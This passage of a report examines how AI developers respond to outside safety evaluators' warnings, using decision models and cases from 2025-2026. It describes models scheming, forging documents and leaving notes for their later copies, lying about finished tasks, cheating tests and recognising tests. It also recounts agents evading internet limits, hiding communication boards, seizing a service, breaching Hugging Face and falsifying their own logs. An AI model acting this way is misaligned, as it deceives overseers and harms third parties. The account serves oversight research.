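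However, more capacity for repairs doesn't always make an evaluation more valuable. A company that could repair everything for free would do so whatever the evaluators found. Findings are especially useful when a company suspects two faults but has time to fix only one. Zhang and Esposito derive these results mathematically, but their data, which come from an AI system that interviews job applicants, do not test them. The results also concern only the company's own response, and a report the company ignores can still be valuable if a customer cancels an order or a minister intervenes.

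### When the developer doubts the evaluator

So far we have assumed that the developer takes the evaluator's word at face value, but it may suspect that safety organisations always want a little more caution than the facts justify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of problem using a model in which a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects both. When their interests differ, the sender reports only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in. The more similar their interests, the more informative the messages can be.

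For example, suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The developer wants precautions that match the danger, and the evaluator always wants them 0.1 higher. If the developer took exact figures literally, an evaluator that found a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. The developer would learn to subtract from the reported figures, the evaluator would add more to compensate, and the figures would soon become meaningless.

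The evaluator can still convey useful information with two words, "low" for danger below 0.3 and "high" for danger above it. The developer responds with precautions of 0.15 and 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the evaluator wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it never gains by using the wrong word. But if the evaluator wanted 0.25 more precaution than the developer, even these two words would carry no information. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full disclosure is possible when interests coincide, and talk conveys nothing useful when they are directly opposed.

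All this applies only to claims that the receiver cannot check. If an evaluator hands over a log of the model writing a hidden login, with the instructions that produced it, the developer can check the claim without trusting the evaluator. This is a good argument for giving evaluators deep access, since those who can point to the developer's own records depend less on its trust.

### Influence without authority

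An evaluator that cannot order a halt may still decide what happens. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate but will usually defer to one who knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

In their theory the boss learns the facts with probability E and then chooses her favourite project, worth B to her. Otherwise she relies on the subordinate, who learns the facts with probability e and proposes his own favourite, worth on average αB to her. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own investigation, is

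E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The number α measures how closely the evaluator's interests agree with the executive's. The evaluator has the most real authority when the executive has no time to investigate (low E), the evaluator has investigated thoroughly (high e), and their interests are similar (high α).

Urgency makes a decision-maker more likely to accept a proposal without checking it. Just before a launch, the decision-maker is usually considering a proposal to release the model, made by the team that built it. A deadline may therefore increase that team's influence rather than the evaluator's, even when a danger is imminent.

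Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate with formal authority, whom the boss cannot overrule, has more reason to investigate, while the boss has less. If the same holds here, evaluators with authority to halt would test harder, and developers might put less effort into their own checks. Developers might also become more secretive, because in this theory people tend to withhold information from a superior whose aims are very different from theirs. They may share more if the aims are close. The theory is about bosses and employees, though, and a developer and an outside nonprofit may behave differently.

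### Strong measures in reserve

The publicity cost in the worked example could come from newspapers or from fear of what a regulator might do next. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend an "enforcement pyramid". A regulator begins with persuasion and, if the company refuses to cooperate, moves up through warning letters, fines and prosecution to suspending and finally revoking its licence. The regulator relents when the company starts to comply. They argue that persuasion settles most cases because companies know the regulator can go as far as revoking their licences.

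A single drastic penalty works less well. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air. It can hardly ever use that power, and the stations know it. In the worked example, a one-in-ten chance of a 4-unit penalty adds 0.4 to the expected loss from ignoring a warning, which is enough to make the developer halt. A 40-unit penalty adds only 0.2 if the developer thinks the chance of receiving it is one in 200.

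Bad publicity can also give a decision-maker reason to heed a warning. Braithwaite and a colleague interviewed executives at large companies that had been through public scandals. Serious damage to profits was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their companies'. So the 0.3 in the example need not be money. Ayres and Braithwaite also observed that inspectors who acted as friendly persuaders got more information than tough enforcers did, and that employees often tipped off the friendly inspectors. An evaluator who depends on conversations with staff might lose some of those conversations by gaining the power to punish.

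The evidence for the theory is thinner than its popularity might suggest. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, but Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, concedes that these data cannot measure how effective the regulators were. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects speaking softly with strong powers in reserve as a general theory of social action, because nonviolent resistance movements succeed more often than armed ones. Armed resistance is very different from fining a technology company, though, and the approach may still work well for regulating business.

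### Rivals

A developer that halts alone may lose customers to a competitor without making the world much safer. Suppose a rival will release a similar model anyway, so that halting removes only half the danger, and the first developer would suffer equally from a disaster caused by either company. Suppose also that halting loses it 0.5 units' worth of customers. The developer then loses 1.85 units in total if it halts and 0.7 if it ignores the warning, so the publicity cost needed for a halt rises from 0.3 to 1.15. Halting would still be better for society, because customers switching companies is mostly not a social loss. But if halting alone removed less than a seventh of the danger, the benefit to society wouldn't justify the delay.

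A company may pause for safety even when it has a rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two companies that can each develop at any speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever, and the risk can grow with the gap. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither company gains by changing its plan), and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible.

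The mathematics gives a rough idea of how large the risk must be. Let D be the rate at which each company's profits grow when both race at full speed, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. When the two companies start level and safety research is keeping up, joint restraint pays better than permanent racing if the effective yearly risk is at least (1 − g) × D. If profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is 5% a year. That is high, partly because Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own losses. Restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about harm to others.

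It seems to follow that a credible warning can sometimes lead both companies to stop racing and pause, by convincing them that the risk is higher than they thought. A confidential warning to one of them would do less, because the other would keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress for a while, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An evaluator who reported truthfully on internal models might therefore help even without finding a fault.

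*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that a moratorium can be in a country's self-interest. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players responded to what their opponents had just done. A warning may therefore have the least effect on a developer that is trying to catch up.

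### What an evaluator risks by warning

The evaluator has interests of its own, and the developer often controls its future access to models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Outside researchers can also face legal threats for probing a model, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

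The effect of withholding warnings depends on which ones the evaluator withholds. If it withholds half of them at random, the rest are as credible as before, but 12 of the 20 dangerous models pass without a warning, up from four. If it withholds mainly the doubtful ones, it might warn about 70% of dangerous models and only 2% of safe ones. A warning would then be right 42% of the time, and the developer would heed it without publicity. Some reluctance to warn can therefore be useful. But an evaluator afraid of losing access may be most reluctant to give the warnings that would be most damaging to the developer, which are probably the ones that matter.

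An evaluator whose donors expect alarming news has the opposite temptation, to warn too often. If it warned about 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, fewer than 5% of its warnings would be right.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to the people they assess. The field is so small, though, that a replacement may know less about the developer's systems. Even with these measures, evaluators still depend on the developer for access as long as it can decline to invite anyone back.

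### How reliable the tests are

The 80% and the 10% are the weakest inputs to the calculation. Measuring them would require a large collection of AI models whose dangers were already known, and no such collection exists for rare and severe harms. But plenty of evidence shows that testing conditions are poor.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators commonly receive only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Time pressure affects both how much evaluators can test and what they can conclude. In its week with GPT-5.5, SecureBio did not systematically check whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and the model's frequent refusals made some of the other results hard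 to interpret.

AI models can also often tell when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 746 records from tests and real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The newest model from each of the three leading American developers did better than its predecessors. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

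It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such thoughts reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment, on openly available models, in which the same kind of change had small effects at most. OpenAI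 lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

If dangerous models do behave better in tests, the main effect is that evaluators catch fewer of them. Suppose an evaluator catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, with the same false alarms. Only 7.5% of warnings are then correct, and the chance that a model that passes without a warning is dangerous triples, from about 0.45% to 1.3%. Clean reports might mislead developers and governments more than warnings do.

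Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether findings mean much outside the specific settings of the test, although he thinks they can still be very meaningful. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

Even a good result goes out of date. Zhang and Esposito followed their AI interviewer through 2,611 scored interviews over five months. Its reliability changed noticeably even between recorded updates, so after about five weeks an old evaluation was a poor guide to its current performance. The five-week estimate is imprecise and comes from one commercial product. Two human reviewers' scores for the same batches also differed by 0.79 standard deviations, a large gap. The harsher reviewer joined partway through the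 study, which hid much of the system's improvement.

### Predictions and limits

If this reasoning is roughly right, several patterns should appear in the records of actual warnings:

- Developers should add safeguards much more often than they delay a release, and delay more readily when the delay is short.
- A warning should lead to more action when the developer can reproduce the finding, or when the evaluator has raised few false alarms before.
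- Publication should matter most when outsiders would bear most of the harm. If the developer would be the main victim, as when its own agents damage its own systems, a private message may be enough.
- A close rival should make a halt less likely, unless the rival has received the same warning and believes it.
- Authority to halt should change the outcome most when both sides accept the finding and disagree about the cost.

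Some of these would be hard to tell apart in practice. For instance, if evaluators publish their best-supported warnings, either the publication or the strong evidence could explain the response.

The theory also doesn't provide the numbers, and the result depends on them. The developer in the example halts without any pressure if severe harm is 500 times as bad as a delay, but if it is only five times as bad, ignoring the warning is better even for society as a whole. Executives don't necessarily calculate like this, either. Ayres and Braithwaite found that the same manager could try to maximise profit in one meeting and act as a conscientious citizen in the next. Finally, the calculation cannot show whether a particular warning caused the response that followed it.

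## Documented cases: warnings about AI models before release

Only a few outside warnings about AI models close to release are public, and there is only one in which an evaluator told a developer not to deploy the model it had tested.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model, saved partway through training, for deception and sabotage. In its tests, Apollo puts a model in a fictional workplace, gives it a goal and lets it discover that the people in charge want something else. In the harsher version, Apollo also tells the model that only the goal matters.

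Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports Apollo's findings on the snapshot. It engaged in strategic deception more than any other advanced model Apollo had studied. It sometimes forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often.

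Neither company has said when Apollo gave this advice. One test record, in which the snapshot forges a farming company's commitment to animal welfare, is dated 29 April 2025, about three weeks before release. But Apollo generated believable dates for its scenarios, so the date is only weak evidence of when the test took place.

Anthropic replied in the system card that its own staff had largely seen the same behaviour. It attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a problem it had not yet corrected. After several rounds of changes to the training, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out, Anthropic judged the final model about as cautious as earlier ones. It also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, with company names like "SocialMedia Co.", though it called the increase in the behaviour over its previous model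 "highly concerning". Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model, but it added them because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons, not in response to Apollo.

Nobody ran Apollo's tests on the final model before release. Anthropic used its own similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the system card overall but called it strange not to bring Apollo back. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* raises the concern that an audit that finds many obvious problems leaves no time to look for hidden ones, and that the snapshot's obedience may have masked other causes of deception.

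Apollo Research tested the released model after the launch. *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published four weeks after the launch, compares it with the snapshot. When the instructions merely stated a goal, or gave none, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, but still more often than any of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. When the instructions pushed the goal hard, scheming did not change significantly; the released model did better on four tests and worse on three. The extra training had therefore solved part of the problem, and Anthropic could have learned which part from a retest before release.

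Apollo's advice may have strengthened the case for repairs that were already under way, but there is no public evidence that it did more than that. Anthropic did not release the snapshot and trained the model further, as Apollo later said it had wanted. But developers have little reason to release an early snapshot, and Anthropic already knew about the problem. Neither company has mentioned a change to the launch date. In a later risk report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that early alignment evaluations had influenced training mainly "at a high level", for instance in how much harmlessness training to use. It did not single out Apollo's evaluation.

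The advice against internal deployment is even harder to trace. Anthropic's employees used Opus 4 for coding before its release. Another AI model reviewed over 95% of roughly 15,000 records from the first week, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. Anthropic does not say which snapshot the employees had, or whether they started before or after Apollo's advice, so they may have been using the version that Apollo had warned about.

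Anthropic made the advice public on the day it released the model, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was among the first press reports. By then publicity could no longer affect the release, but it led Apollo Research to clarify its statement, which some people had misunderstood. Apollo explained that it had meant a "soft" recommendation to investigate and train the model further before deployment, and that it was unsure whether it had been too cautious. It hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the model or which safeguards would be deployed with it. It promised more specific advice in future.

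### METR and the gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copies, so a warning after release is of little use.

To find out what a malicious user could do with the model, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and tested whether it would reach the "High" capability threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method. It considered only suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days. It did not ask the outsiders whether to release the model. METR's criticisms were therefore not warnings in the strict sense, but the case shows in unusual detail how a developer handled an evaluator's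 requests.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR lists eight as implemented and presumably considers the ninth only partly addressed.

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

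Several of the urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can spot mistakes in lab procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the fourth, so a model's result on it could determine whether the model counted as "High". OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated models' performance and reran all the models on it. It also added lab procedures with deliberate errors to the harmful training data. In response to other urgent requests, OpenAI described the attacker it had in mind, published results from before and after it removed the model's tendency to refuse, and showed how performance on one test changed when the model had more computing power.

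The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria on when to call a model "High". OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI also gave METR reasons for its other refusals, but METR's account does not include them. The only suggestion about safeguards was low priority, and by then OpenAI had removed safeguards from the review's scope.

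OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other eleven, so METR's priorities seem to have mattered a good deal. This explanation is simpler than the idea that OpenAI accepted technical improvements and resisted anything that would limit its freedom to act, and it fits the numbers at least as well.

There is fairly good evidence that METR's review led OpenAI to change its tests, because OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had followed. That evidence does not extend to the decision to release the model. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High" and released it. Sam Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, but METR does not connect the delay with its review. METR had asked roughly what result would have stopped the release, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the answer.

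### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise set up a later catastrophe. These reviews came after the models' release, so they could not have prevented it, but they are the best public record of an evaluator and a developer arguing over evidence.

The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR began its official review in August 2025, three months after Opus 4 came out. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model could learn to pursue bad goals without putting them into words, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model wasn't recognising its tests.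 It also wanted to know how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or tamper with training data, because existing models might manage it if Anthropic took no precautions.

In one exchange, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to conceal what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the Apollo case, because Anthropic changed its answer in response to METR's questions.

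Over the whole review, significant objections fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. METR recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on the models' reasoning in future, and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps towards this.

The second report was on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, six days before sending METR the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed bad behaviour, partly because the model could recognise that it was being tested. METR had caught the model cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

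METR also thought Anthropic had weak evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected the follow-up might have pressured them.

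Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In one answer, it told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had been flawed and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. Anthropic also admitted that an automated check for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. METR downgraded its objection because Anthropic's staff had reviewed those tasks for anything worse than the rest.

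After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections, but the main disagreements remained. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the first version. Neither version records any change to the model or its availability. METR also recommended monitoring close to 100% of employees' coding sessions with Claude instead of 10%, and it isn't known whether Anthropic did so because of the review.

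METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator deciding before release would not have had this evidence. If METR had had the authority to halt the release, it might have had to either approve the model on weaker evidence or block one that it later considered safe enough.

### Weaknesses that remained at release

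Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the British institute found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. Its experts developed the jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the updated safeguards because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured version. OpenAI has not said how long before release this happened, and it did not publicly commit to waiting for another test.

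OpenAI had some other evidence that its safeguards worked. In separate campaigns, outside testers looked for jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked every serious one that OpenAI had verified. This makes it more plausible that the repair worked, but it does not replace a retest by the institute using its own method. The institute's finding very likely prompted at least some of the updates, since they came straight after it. In July, OpenAI described its testing of GPT-5.6's safeguards as more intensive than for any earlier release. That may be partly because of this episode, or simply because the new model is better at hacking.

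The GPT-5.5 system card also reports that when Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task, it lied about having completed it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo did not find evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe than earlier models, and it gave no public advice against release. OpenAI disclosed the result and released the model. Given Apollo's overall conclusion, this was not obviously unreasonable, but users had a model that was about four times as likely as GPT-5.4 to lie in that situation.

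In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The institute's summary of the finding includes no response from OpenAI.

Sometimes the weakness is that the evaluator gives no formal assessment, which is easier to overlook than a bad one. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's contributions to system cards, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the evaluator declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic had no obligation to wait for one and released the model without it.

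### Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release, though no outsider is known to have warned against the model. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and the company feared that attackers would benefit if everyone had it. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive use, although its safety framework did not require this restriction.

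Outside groups, including government bodies, had also tested the model, and Anthropic included their results in its overall risk assessment. Those results may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic attributes it to the findings of its own testing. The restriction did not apply inside the company, where employees had been using an early version widely since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review. Anthropic had introduced that review because it worried about damage to its own systems.

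Anthropic's own staff had stronger evidence than Apollo, because a working attack on a real browser is harder to dispute than a forged document in an invented company. They also knew about the planned safeguards and the likely customers, which Apollo did not. Anthropic probably gave up less by restricting the release than it would have with a full halt, because it could still use the model and supply it to partners. The case shows that a developer can voluntarily restrict a release when it trusts the evidence, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would have done so because an outsider asked.

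### The responses compared

The table uses the range of responses set out earlier, from stopping a release to not responding. No outside warning here is known to have stopped or delayed a release, but only Apollo, in its advice on Opus 4, asked a developer to withhold anything.

| Finding or advice | When | Strongest known response | Evidence that it caused the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on Opus 4 | Perhaps three weeks before release | Added safeguards, in the form of more safety training | Weak; Anthropic had seen the same problem |
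| METR on the gpt-oss tests | Before release; date unknown | Improved the tests; refused some requests with reasons | Good for the tests, none for the release |
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 | After release | Corrected its disclosure | Strong |
| METR on Opus 4.6 | After release | Revised its disclosure | Strong |
| UK institute on GPT-5.5 | Before release; date unknown | Added safeguards | Fairly strong |
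| Apollo on GPT-5.5 | Before release; date unknown | Disclosed the result | None needed; the system card prints Apollo's finding |
| UK institute on Astra | Published September 2026 | None known | None |
| Anthropic's own staff on Mythos | Before general release | Changed the release, limiting it to partners | Strong, but not an outside warning |

### The warnings nobody sees

These cases are not a representative sample. Most are public because a developer published the finding or allowed the evaluator to publish it, and developers may respond differently to warnings they keep private.

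The bias could be large. Suppose developers receive 20 serious warnings and act on ten. If eight of the warnings they acted on become public, but only two of those they ignored, developers will appear to heed 80% of warnings when they heed half. The error can also go the other way. A developer that quietly fixes a problem during training may never mention that an outsider found it, so a successful warning goes uncounted.

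Companies also differ in how much they publish, so comparing them by their number of public warnings would make the more open ones look more dangerous. Anthropic drew unflattering headlines for publishing Apollo's advice, while Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for system cards that were late or missing.

Published summaries can omit an evaluator's warnings. Apollo's list covers 16 system-card assessments from August 2024 to July 2026, 12 of them for OpenAI. None of the one-line findings mentions advice against deployment, not even the one on Opus 4, where Apollo gave such advice.

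At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between a draft and the published version of OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss. The comparison concerned the criteria for "High", the subject of the urgent request that OpenAI had resisted most. METR disclosed the edit and said that its conclusions stayed the same. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March 2026 review entirely, but it had let METR announce that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

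A developer can also prevent a warning by not submitting the model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. It declined to let the British institute test the model before the launch, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". Anthropic may have had reasons other than avoiding a warning. The American government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, and British officials saw the refusal as part of a wider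 protectionist shift among American technology companies.

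## Documented cases: warnings from evaluators working with internal data in 2026

In 2026 a few evaluators began working in developers' offices, where they could study how the companies monitored and used their own models. Their warnings covered problems as small as a software bug, which took less than a day to fix, and as broad as the speed of a company's entire research programme.

### A bug fixed within a day

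In March, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Among other things, he found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after he found it.

METR describes no formal procedure for escalating such a finding, and one was hardly necessary here. Anthropic's staff were available throughout the visit, the repair evidently took little work, and an unmonitored agent would have endangered Anthropic first. It is unusually clear that the warning caused the repair, since METR describes the weaknesses as new and the repair followed at once. By late March, Anthropic had patched some of the other weaknesses, but not all.

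The visit contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the pilot assessment on which METR based its warning about rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had published the report by the end of May. That month, agents at OpenAI began getting around the limits on their internet access. There is no sign that METR's general warning led anyone at OpenAI to look for such behavior.

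### From the first signs to the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face makes it possible to measure how long a sign of danger can go unrecognised. OpenAI's own staff and monitoring tools, rather than independent evaluators, detected the early signs, and OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time.

According to OpenAI, the trouble began with tasks that were accidentally impossible. During training in May, agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks, and found that the agents were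 using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents overloaded the service, and it went down. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the test.

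Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents.

| Sign | Date | First response | Days until OpenAI recognised its part in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | None described | 55 |
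| A monitoring tool raises an alert | 27 June | Staff investigate and let the test continue | 23 |
| Responders find that agents control the service | 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline and repairs it | 15 |
| Hugging Face announces a breach | 16 July | OpenAI asks about its own data | 4 |
| A monitoring tool raises another alert | 19 July | Staff investigate | 1 |

The 55-day figure is a little unfair to OpenAI, because nobody could have recognised in May an attack that took place in July. But staff could have recognised that agents were communicating and evading restrictions, and some did. OpenAI concedes, however, that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. Of the five steps from warning to action, OpenAI had completed detection,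 but the warning had not reached the people who could decide, at least not in a form they understood.

A UN-mandated scientific panel reached much the same view. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quickly. It blocked the test on 20 July, had shut down most work with the family of models involved by 23 July, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. This is the clearest halt in any of the 2026 cases, and it followed actual harm. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by halting, because the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

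Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in two weeks later. OpenAI dismantled the first message board on 5 July, but agents replaced it within three days. Some of these agents had been trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open, so recognising the problem in May might have helped more than halting one test in June. An evaluator with authority to halt the test would have needed to see the same signs as the staff on call and take them more seriously.

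### The outside investigation

OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research, which published their findings on 26 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and then to fill gaps they had pointed out. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

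The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. This is worrying because future investigations will depend on the same kind of record.

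OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. So the investigators did not examine why OpenAI's staff had missed the significance of the signs in May, which is a central question for understanding why warnings fail.

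On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR set out what an investigation of this kind requires. The Decoder reports that METR's requests included the ability to search training data for similar incidents. The team got much narrower access. Charnock and colleagues add that it could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

The three evaluators also had far too many records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The messages were easy to misunderstand. Until the third visit, the team believed that a recurring term in them meant a project phase, when it was an agent's name.

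OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR also admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement in drafting and editing the report. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission confirms that the need to stay on good terms with developers can influence what an evaluator writes, even when they don't pay it.

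### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the compromised service from the part of its research systems where agents run, restricted the agents' internet access and expanded its monitoring of their written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Someone who can end the experiment is on call day and night for the most serious alerts.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, the staff on call let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a good reason to let it continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and on clearer rules about who may pause work and who may approve restarting it.

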